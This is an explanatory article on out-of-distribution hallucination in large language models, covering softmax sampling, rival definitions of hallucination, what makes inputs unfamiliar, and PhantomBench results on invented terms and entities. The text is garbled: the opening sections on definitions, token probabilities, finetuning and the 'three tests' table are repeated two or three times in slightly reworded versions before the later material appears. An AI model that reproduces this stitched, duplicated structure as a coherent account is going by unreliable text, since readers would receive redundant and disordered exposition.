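# Out-of-distribution hallucination in large language models

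## What counts as a hallucination and as an out-of-distribution input

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a plausible, fluent output that is false or has no support in the model's training data or in the text the user supplied. Hallucinations can follow ordinary questions, but an out-of-distribution hallucination follows an input that differs sharply from anything in the training data.

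*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the example of a user who asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. No such shop exists, yet the model describes its unique collection of novels. A database would return nothing for a missing record, but a language model has no such step because of how it produces text.

### From a prompt to a probability for every token

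A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt (the text so far), it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of the prompt "So long and thanks for", after which a hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a whole answer, and each step treats the tokens already drawn as fixed.

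The probabilities come from scores. For each token *i* the model computes a number *z*ᵢ, which can be positive or negative, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The exponential is always positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula doesn't depend on whether the prompt makes sense, so even a string of random letters produces scores and a complete probability distribution.

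The division also discards the overall level of the scores. In a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering every score by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, as if none of the three fitted at all, gives exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores count. A flat distribution, with probability spread thinly over many tokens, does carry some information about uncertainty, but the program still picks a token.

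A model never stays silent by default. Its response ends when it picks a special end marker, which is an entry in its vocabulary and must be probable enough to be picked, like any other. The words "I don't know" must also be probable enough to be picked.

In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The aim is to approximate the training distribution, which is the probability distribution over texts that the training examples came from. Error is usually measured as the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts *x* from this distribution, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*. Texts that almost never occur in the distribution contribute almost nothing to this average. Pretraining therefore does little to directly determine how the model handles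 such texts, and its behaviour on them is a by-product of what it learned from others.

Finetuning is further training on chosen examples or rewards. A pretrained model completes text, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so developers train it on pairs of instructions and good responses (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*). They then often train it on rewards from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

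Developers can also use finetuning to teach abstention, which means declining to answer, saying that the model does not know, or questioning the premise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know", but it then fails completely at matching the distribution of text. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that because training does not penalize guesses, a model begins by hallucinating "100% of the time", and companies then bring the rate down to a tolerable level. This account seems right to me, except that 100% is too high.

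## What counts as a hallucination and as an out-of-distribution input

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible output that is false or has no support in either the model's training data or the text the user supplied. Hallucinations can follow ordinary questions, but those that follow inputs sharply different from anything in the training data are out-of-distribution hallucinations.

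*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the example of a user asking about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. No such shop exists, but the model describes the shop's unique collection of novels. A database would return nothing for a missing record, but a language model has no such step because of how it produces text.

### From a prompt to a probability for every token

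A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given a prompt (the text so far), it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of a hypothetical model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The program draws one token from this distribution, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps many times to produce a whole answer, so the model computes each new set of probabilities from text that includes its own earlier output.

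The probabilities come from scores. For each token *i* the model computes a number *z*ᵢ, which can be positive or negative, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The exponential is always positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula does not depend on whether the prompt makes sense, so even the scores for a string of random letters produce a complete distribution.

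The division also discards the overall level of the scores, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If every score drops by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, as if none of the tokens fitted, the probabilities stay exactly the same. A model can still spread its probability thinly over many tokens, and such a flat distribution carries some information about uncertainty, but the program picks a token regardless.

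A response ends when the program picks a special end marker, which shares the available probability with every other entry in the vocabulary. The program picks the words "I don't know" in the same way, so neither silence nor that answer is automatic.

In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The aim is to approximate the training distribution, which is the probability distribution over texts from which the training examples came. Error is usually measured as the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts from that distribution, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*. Texts that almost never occur in the distribution contribute almost nothing to this average, so pretraining puts little direct constraint on what the model does with them.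 Its behaviour on such inputs is largely a by-product of what it learned from other texts.

A pretrained model completes text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Finetuning trains it further on chosen examples or rewards. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers finetune a model first on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then on rewards from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

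Developers can also use finetuning to teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying that it does not know, or questioning the premise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but fails at the basic goal of matching the distribution of text. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that training does not penalize guessing, so a model starts out hallucinating all the time, and companies then reduce the rate to a level they can accept. This account is probably right that the rate falls but overstates how high it starts, because people also write "I don't know", and a pretrained model will reproduce the phrase about as often as its training text calls for it.

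### Three tests that disagree

Researchers have not agreed on one meaning of "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement in a summary that the source document did not support, even if the statement was true. They later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

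This scheme fits chatbots poorly, because users often supply no source. Huang and colleagues replaced it with two categories, factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. In one of their examples, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish answers "Paris". Recent surveys often put all of these in one broad category. For instance, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) counts content as hallucinated if it is false, contradicts itself or lacks a reliable basis.

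These definitions use three tests: whether the output is false, whether the training data fail to support it, and whether it contradicts the prompt. Bang and colleagues describe cases in which the tests give different results. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and in December 2024 a user asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. This is false, because Paris hosted the games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data.

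| Output | False? | Unsupported by the training data? | Contradicts the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In December 2024 the model names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics | Yes | No | No |
| The user supplies a text that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the text places them; the model answers Paris | No | No | Yes |
| The model describes the nonexistent Storyhouse bookstore | Yes | Yes | No |

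Huang and colleagues would class the Tokyo answer as a factuality hallucination. Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because outdated answers and fabrications need different fixes. A developer can correct an outdated answer by giving the model newer facts. The model can avoid inventing a bookstore by abstaining, which requires no added knowledge. Their definition is hard for outsiders to apply because it depends on the training data, which they can rarely consult, whereas anyone can check where the Olympics took place.

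Liu and colleagues try to reconcile competing definitions of hallucination by treating each as a choice of three things: a reference "world" that fixes what is true, a rule for which part of it the model can access, and a policy for resolving conflicts. In their opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world. The framework is useful for anyone designing a test, though it doesn't settle which world to choose.

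Their formal definition also misses some invented claims. It labels each claim true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. In another of their examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a capital, "Freedstadt", and a population of two million. They mark the capital as false because a retrieved document states that Freedonia has no real capital, but they mark the population only as unknown. If the model had invented the population alone, its output would not have counted as a hallucination, though it would under a definition that also covers unsupported output.

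Kalai and colleagues make the idealised assumption in their mathematics that the training data contain only valid statements. This narrows the difference between defining hallucinations as false and defining them as unsupported, because a false statement then has no support in the data. Real corpora contain many mistakes, so *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by their likely origin: misremembered training data, accurate repetition of errors in the data, or fabrication. The Storyhouse answer is a fabrication, which counts as a hallucination under either definition. The choice of definition therefore matters less for nonexistent things than for outdated or disputed facts. It also matters a good deal for any overall hallucination rate. *LAAF*, a framework for accountability in applications that use language models, gives no combined rate because the studies it reviews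 use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains.

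## What counts as a hallucination and as an out-of-distribution input

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A hallucination is fluent, plausible output that is false or has no support in the model's training data or in the text the user supplied. Some hallucinations follow ordinary questions, but out-of-distribution hallucinations follow inputs that differ sharply from anything in the training data.

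*HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a user asking about a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The model replies with a description of the shop's unique collection of novels. Because of how it produces text, a language model has no step like the one in which a database returns nothing for a missing record.

### From a prompt to a probability for every token

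A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt (the text so far), it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a made-up example in which the prompt is "So long and thanks for" and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It builds a whole answer by repeating this step many times, and each round treats the tokens already generated as fixed.

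The probabilities come from scores. For each token *i* the model computes a number *z*ᵢ, which can be positive or negative, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The exponential is always positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula doesn't depend on whether the prompt makes sense, so even a string of random letters produces scores and a complete probability distribution.

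The division also discards the overall level of the scores. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering every score by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, as if none of the three fitted, leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A flat distribution, with probability spread thinly over many tokens, still carries some information about uncertainty, but the program picks a token anyway.

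A response ends when the program picks a special end marker, which competes for probability with every other entry in the vocabulary. The words "I don't know" have to be picked the same way, so neither silence nor that answer is automatic.

In pretraining, developers use a very large body of text to adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The aim is to approximate the training distribution, which is the probability distribution over texts from which the training examples came. The usual measure of failure is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts *x* from the training distribution, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*. Texts that almost never occur in that distribution contribute almost nothing to the average. Pretraining therefore does little to directly constrain how the model handles such texts, and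 its behaviour on them is largely a by-product of what it learned from other texts.

A pretrained model completes text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers usually address this by finetuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how they train it first on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then on rewards from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

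Developers can also use finetuning to teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying that it does not know, or questioning the premise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but fails at the basic goal of matching the distribution of text. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that training does not penalize guessing, so a model starts out hallucinating all the time, and companies then reduce the rate to a level they can accept. It is probably right that the rate falls, but it probably overstates how high the rate starts, since people also write "I don't know" and a pretrained model can learn the phrase from them.

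### Three tests that disagree

Researchers have not agreed on one meaning of "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement in a summary that the source document did not support, even a true one. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

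This scheme fits chatbots poorly, because users often supply no source. Huang and colleagues replaced it with a division between factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or cannot be checked against it, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. In one of their examples, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish answers the question instead. Recent surveys often group all of these under one broad definition. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for instance, includes content that is false, logically contradictory or without a reliable basis.

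These definitions use three tests: whether the output is false, whether it lacks support in the training data, and whether it contradicts the prompt. Bang and colleagues describe cases where the tests give different results. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and in December 2024 a user asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. This is false, because Paris hosted the games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data.

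| Output | False? | Unsupported by the training data? | Contradicts the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In December 2024 the model names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics | Yes | No | No |
| The user supplies a text that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the text places them; the model answers Paris | No | No | Yes |
| The model describes the nonexistent Storyhouse bookstore | Yes | Yes | No |

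The Tokyo answer is a factuality hallucination by the standard of Huang and colleagues. Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination, partly for a practical reason. A developer can fix an outdated answer by giving the model newer facts, whereas preventing an invented bookstore means getting the model to abstain, which adds no knowledge. But their definition is hard for outsiders to apply because it uses the training data as the standard, and outsiders can rarely consult that data, while anyone can check where the Olympics took place.

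Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the competing definitions by treating each as a choice of three things: a reference "world" that fixes what is true, a rule for which part of it the model can see, and a policy for resolving conflicts. In their opening example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world. Specifying these choices is useful when designing a test, but the framework doesn't determine which world to use.

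Their formal definition can also miss invented details. They label each claim true, false or unknown, and count an output as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. In another of their examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a capital, "Freedstadt", and a population of two million. They mark the capital as false because a retrieved document states that Freedonia has no real capital, but they mark the population only as unknown. If the model had invented only the population, its output would not count as a hallucination under their definition, but it would under one that also covers unsupported output.

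Kalai and colleagues make the idealised assumption in their mathematics that the training data contain only valid statements. A factual error then has no support in the data, so the conflict between "false" and "unsupported" disappears. Real corpora contain many mistakes, so *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by their likely origin: a faulty recollection of the data, a repetition of something wrong in the data, or a fabrication. The Storyhouse answer is a fabrication and counts as a hallucination under both definitions. The choice of definition thus matters less for nonexistent things than for outdated or disputed facts. It also matters a good deal for any overall figure. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, gives no combined frequency for its types of hallucination because the underlying studies use incompatible definitions,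 prompts and domains.

### What makes an input out-of-distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one whose content, form or combination of parts would be very improbable under the training distribution.

Inputs are called unfamiliar when their form is ordinary but the pretrained model knows little or nothing about their concepts. For example, in *PhantomBench*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and used it to replace "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". The question "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" has the same form as many ordinary questions about terminology.

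A combination can also be improbable when every part of it is familiar, as with the "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" in Jung and Gonen's collection. Triathlons and shooting championships both appear in plenty of text, but a triathlon is hardly ever mentioned as part of a shooting championship. The line between such a combination and an unfamiliar concept is not sharp, since no model has data on the combined event. However, the familiar parts have their own associations, which a model can use to produce a wrong answer.

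An input can also be out-of-distribution because its task or format is unusual. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question in college mathematics about the value of (1 + *i*)¹⁰. The first four options are of the usual kind, and the fourth, 32*i*, is correct. The fifth option reads "The correct answer is A".

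Misspelling is a milder way for an input's form to be unusual. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put single-character typos into questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though it usually mentioned the typos in its reasoning. The misspelled questions still have correct answers, so a model should answer them. It should abstain when asked about entermolecule chemistry, but a model that abstained on every unusual input would fail in another way.

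None of this applies to an unseen fact, which is absent from the training data even though the question about it is ordinary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. People often ask for birthdays, and the web contains many of them, but this one was missing, or too rare to learn, and could not be inferred from other people's birthdays. More text of the same kind might well include the date, but it would not make entermolecule chemistry any more likely. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat birthdays as arbitrary facts, for which they prove lower bounds on error, and list OOD prompts as a separate cause.

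Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) draw the line elsewhere. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they use the biography of a little-known person as their example of an unfamiliar query, and they describe such queries as outside the pretraining distribution. Kalai and colleagues look at the kind of question, whereas Kang and colleagues look at what the model has learned about its subject, so the two groups could classify the same question differently. Only the first criterion separates unseen from OOD, because a fact's absence from the training data does not by itself make a question about it improbable.

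Kang and colleagues distinguish between inputs outside a model's pretraining distribution, which tend to produce plausible but false answers, and inputs outside its finetuning distribution, which tend to produce nonsense. They start from this distinction and do not test it directly, but it is reasonable to expect because finetuning teaches the form of a good answer, while most of the content comes from pretraining. A model given an ordinary question about an unknown subject can still answer in the right form, but it makes up the content. To isolate this case, they tested their models on new questions from the same source as the finetuning data, so that only the subject matter could be unfamiliar.

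### Why the boundary is hard to draw

In *Specifying hallucinations*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in May 2023, Nathan Lambert describes a hallucination as the choice of a next token far from the training distribution, and then asks what could count as "far". Every token presumably has some numerical reason behind it. Lambert observes that, with language, people often decide by asking whether the answer is factually correct. If a model gives 2008 as the year of Barack Obama's inauguration, people call it a hallucination. The correct year is 2009, and the model probably has all the information it needs to get that right, but it sometimes samples the wrong token.

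Lambert's argument is about outputs, but it also applies to inputs. A model can get the Obama question wrong even though the question is very ordinary, so a false answer is not evidence that the input was OOD. Anyone who infers that an input was OOD because the answer was false, and then reports that OOD inputs cause false answers, is reasoning in a circle.

An independent test of distance would avoid the circularity, but it requires choosing a measure. Raw probability is unsuitable because every long text is improbable. The usual correction is perplexity, exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁)) for a text of *T* tokens, which averages over length and rises as the text becomes less predictable. Another approach treats a classifier's low confidence in its answer as a sign that the input is unusual.

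Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared perplexity and classifier confidence on small models and found that each detected different kinds of unfamiliar text. After training on movie reviews, perplexity scored 98.7 at picking out reviews of businesses, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while confidence scored 57.5. The classifier could still tell praise from complaint in 94.4% of the business reviews, so there was little reason for its confidence to drop. When the new texts were news stories on topics absent from training, confidence did better, scoring 78.9 against 60.2 for perplexity. Whether a business review is far from a movie review therefore depends on whether one is comparing the vocabulary or the judgement to be made. Perplexity can also miss strange texts that are repetitive, because repetition makes a text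 more predictable.

Familiarity is also a matter of degree, so any cut-off is a choice. Kang and colleagues scored the unfamiliarity of trivia questions from 0 to 12 by giving the pretrained model a few examples, sampling 12 answers to each question and counting the wrong ones. Because the score is itself a count of the model's errors, it can't be used to show that unfamiliar questions cause more errors. Kang and colleagues used it to study which wrong answers a model gives as the score rises.

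Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to estimate or assume what it contains. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap between its test material and the training data is at most 5% for at least nine in ten open models. Estimating the overlap for closed models requires further assumptions. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia.

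Even a published corpus may be so large and varied that few inputs can be confirmed as OOD. Web text contains typos, for example, so Suresh and colleagues also trained a toy model with 25 million parameters on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no misspellings. Typos are OOD for that model, but it is far smaller and simpler than anything people use.

Questions about invented things partly avoid this problem. Because training sets differ between models, Bang and colleagues built their test of unseen knowledge from things that do not exist. No corpus can contain facts about such things. Jung and Gonen also invented names, and discarded any that they found in a corpus of billions of documents. Even so, an invented name may not stay unseen, because later models can train on any fixed list that researchers publish. Both groups therefore designed their tests to generate new names.

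## How often models describe things that do not exist

In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen asked models when each of 920 invented festivals took place. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, treated the festival as real in 894 cases, while Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in two. These results differ so widely that an average rate means little unless the reader knows how the test works.

### How PhantomBench makes its names

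The collection contains terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and entities, which are names of particular events, works or places. To make terms such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "contempt bonis", Jung and Gonen took real ones of at most four words from medical, scientific or legal lists and replaced the first or last half of each. They drew the replacements from words in the real terms and from blends that kept common prefixes and endings.

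To make up entity names, they counted two- and three-word sequences in real names, mostly from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then completed common sequences such as "Battle for" with rarer words such as "Wagner" to make names like "Battle for Wagner". They left out people's names to avoid privacy problems.

These steps produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, a public corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that occurred at least once. More than 5,500 of those occurred over a thousand times, so shuffling the parts of real names quite often yields another real phrase. After removing some of the names that shared a frame, they had 62,411 concepts, of which 36,901 were terms and 25,510 were entities.

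Two fluent English speakers rated a sample on a five-point scale. They rated the invented terms about as well formed and as specific as rare real ones. They rated the invented entities less specific than real ones, 2.6 against 3.6 on average, and some read more like loose descriptions than names.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as an abstention or a hallucination. Answers that expressed doubt, asked for context or openly switched to a similar real thing counted as abstentions, and all others counted as hallucinations. This required no answer key because the things being described do not exist. On 120 answers that four people had also labelled, the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

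### One invented accident, four questions

The "Delta Air train crash" is one of 680 invented accidents in the collection. Jung and Gonen's first type of question leaves open whether the crash happened, and the other three types assume that it did. The table shows how often three models answered as if an accident were real, across all 680.

| Question | Gemma 3 12B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
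| Is "Delta Air train crash" a real event? | 54.0% | 19.4% | 12.7% |
| What do you know about the event? | 84.4% | 44.1% | 11.8% |
| When did it happen? | 70.7% | 27.9% | 2.9% |
| Where did it happen? | 80.0% | 32.2% | 4.7% |

When asked for the location, Gemma 3 placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, then added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

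An answer can decline to address the question and still include made-up information. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, some of the information was false or about something that does not exist. The sample is small, but it suggests the published rates understate how often users receive made-up information.

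Across the whole collection, the six models that Jung and Gonen tested most fully had average hallucination rates of 16.2% on questions about existence, about 22% on dates, about 29% on places, and 33.4% on meaning. Gemma 3 raises all four averages. Without it, the rates for existence and meaning drop to about 10% and 23%, but the rate for meaning is still more than twice as high.

Averaged over the four kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1%, Mistral 7B 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. Google's older Gemma 2 9B hallucinated about 16.5% of the time, far less often than Gemma 3 12B.

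Jung and Gonen attribute the gap between questions about existence and questions about meaning to a model's tendency to go along with a question that presupposes something exists. This is plausible, but abstaining is also easier when the question is whether a thing exists, because the judge counts "no" as abstaining. A model asked what the thing means has to say unprompted that it may not exist.

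Presupposition also can't explain why Llama did worse on the existence of the accidents than on their dates, or why models did better on some questions that presuppose existence than on others. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place question allows only a narrow range of answers, while many different definitions of a term could sound right. Models also hallucinated more on the paper's additional questions about a term's origin, uses and relation to other terms than on dates and places, which fits this suggestion. A cleaner test of presupposition would ask for the same detail with and without the assumption, for instance by adding "if it happened" to the question about location.

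Gemma 3 affirmed the existence of 46.5% of the invented concepts on average but explained the meaning of 86.7%. Even if it explained every concept it had affirmed, it explained at least 40% without having affirmed them, so taking invented things to be real can't be the only reason it describes them. The model doesn't reliably use whatever it registers about an unfamiliar name when it is asked something other than whether the thing exists.

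### Larger, newer and more specialised models

Most of the six models are small by current standards, so Jung and Gonen also tested others on subsets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The newest was Google's proprietary Gemini 3.6 Flash. It wrongly affirmed the existence of only 6.3% of the terms, yet explained the meaning of 41.6%. For entities, the figures were 9.0% and 30.8%. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrongly affirmed existence about as often but explained fewer meanings, at 37.0% for terms and 18.9% for entities.

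Size helps up to a point. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate on questions about where an invented entity was located fell from 33.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 16.1% for the 14-billion one, then rose to 43.1% for the 32-billion one, the worst of the five. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained 50.9% of the invented terms, against 26.4% for the 8-billion one. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence about size, because the larger model is also a later version (3.3 instead of 3.1) and its training may have differed in other ways. Finetuning can change how readily a model abstains without changing its stored knowledge, so even a comparison within a family may reflect finetuning as much as size.

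Jung and Gonen also report that models which write out their reasoning hallucinate more than those that do not. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, affirmed the existence of 4.1% of the invented terms but named a place of origin or use for 72.7% of them. DeepSeek-R1 32B, a Qwen model finetuned on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, explained the meaning of 67.0% of the terms. However, Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had even higher rates. Because the comparison is between different models, it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

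Varying the amount of reasoning in a single model would be more informative, but the results for GPT-OSS are hard to interpret because it often reached its token limit before giving an answer. At the medium setting, its rate on the place question fell from 72.7% to 43.9%, but it finished only 24.5% of its responses to that question, and Jung and Gonen calculated the rate from finished answers alone. If the model tended to finish when it found an easy reason to abstain, the improvement could come entirely from which responses it finished. At the high setting, it finished so few that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

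Specialised training had no consistent effect either. MedGemma 4B, which Google trained on medical material, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model it was built on. BioMistral 7B hallucinated more often than its general counterpart, at 76.0% compared with 66.8%. The legal model SaulLM 7B hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general Mistral model.

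### Invented names compared with rare ones

An invented name is an extreme case of a rare one, since it never occurs in the corpus. If models sharply distinguished terms that appeared in their training data from terms that did not, they should respond quite differently to a term that occurs ten times and one that never occurs. To check this, Jung and Gonen collected rare real concepts, which occurred at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which occurred at least 500 times.

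Eight models were asked the four basic questions about terms and entities, giving 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, each with its own abstention rate. Across these combinations, abstention on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.777) than with abstention on common ones (0.306). One of the models, OLMo 7B, was pretrained on Dolma, so for that model the counts describe its own pretraining data.

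The way the models abstained was similar too. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types: admitting uncertainty, proposing a similar real thing, asking for context, guessing openly from the parts of the name, and declining to give the detail while assuming that the thing exists. They then measured how far apart two sets of abstentions were with the total variation distance,

½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

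where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of type *k* in the two sets. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no type in common. The median over the eight models was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts. Between invented and common ones it was 0.43. With common concepts, models more often used the last type of abstention, for instance by answering that a concept has no particular date.

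This is fairly good evidence against a sharp boundary at zero occurrences. A model seems to treat names that occur a few times in its training data much like names that never occur there. The correlation does not mean that the two rates are equal. If every model abstained on 80% of invented concepts and 40% of rare ones, the correlation could still be perfect, as long as both rates rose and fell together from question to question. The comparison also leaves out concepts that occur between 16 and 499 times, so it can't show whether abstention declines gradually or drops suddenly over that range.

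Rare concepts also differ from invented ones in that a model's answer about them may be right. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained but did not check whether the models' answers about rare concepts were true. Their results support using invented names to predict when a model will attempt an answer, but provide less evidence about how often that answer will be false.

### What lowers or raises the measured rates

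Some low rates partly reflect general caution. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on real ones. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rates are best read alongside abstention on common concepts. Most of the models abstained much more on invented concepts than on real ones.

Hallucination rates may also be higher because the names are built from familiar parts. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a real condition, so "dermatitis caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading of "levamisole dermatitis" even if nobody uses the phrase. The judge counts such a reading as an abstention if the model presents it as a guess, but not if the model presents it as an established meaning. Some of the hallucinations may therefore be reasonable interpretations with too little hedging,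 which is a milder failure than inventing a disaster in North Tarrytown.

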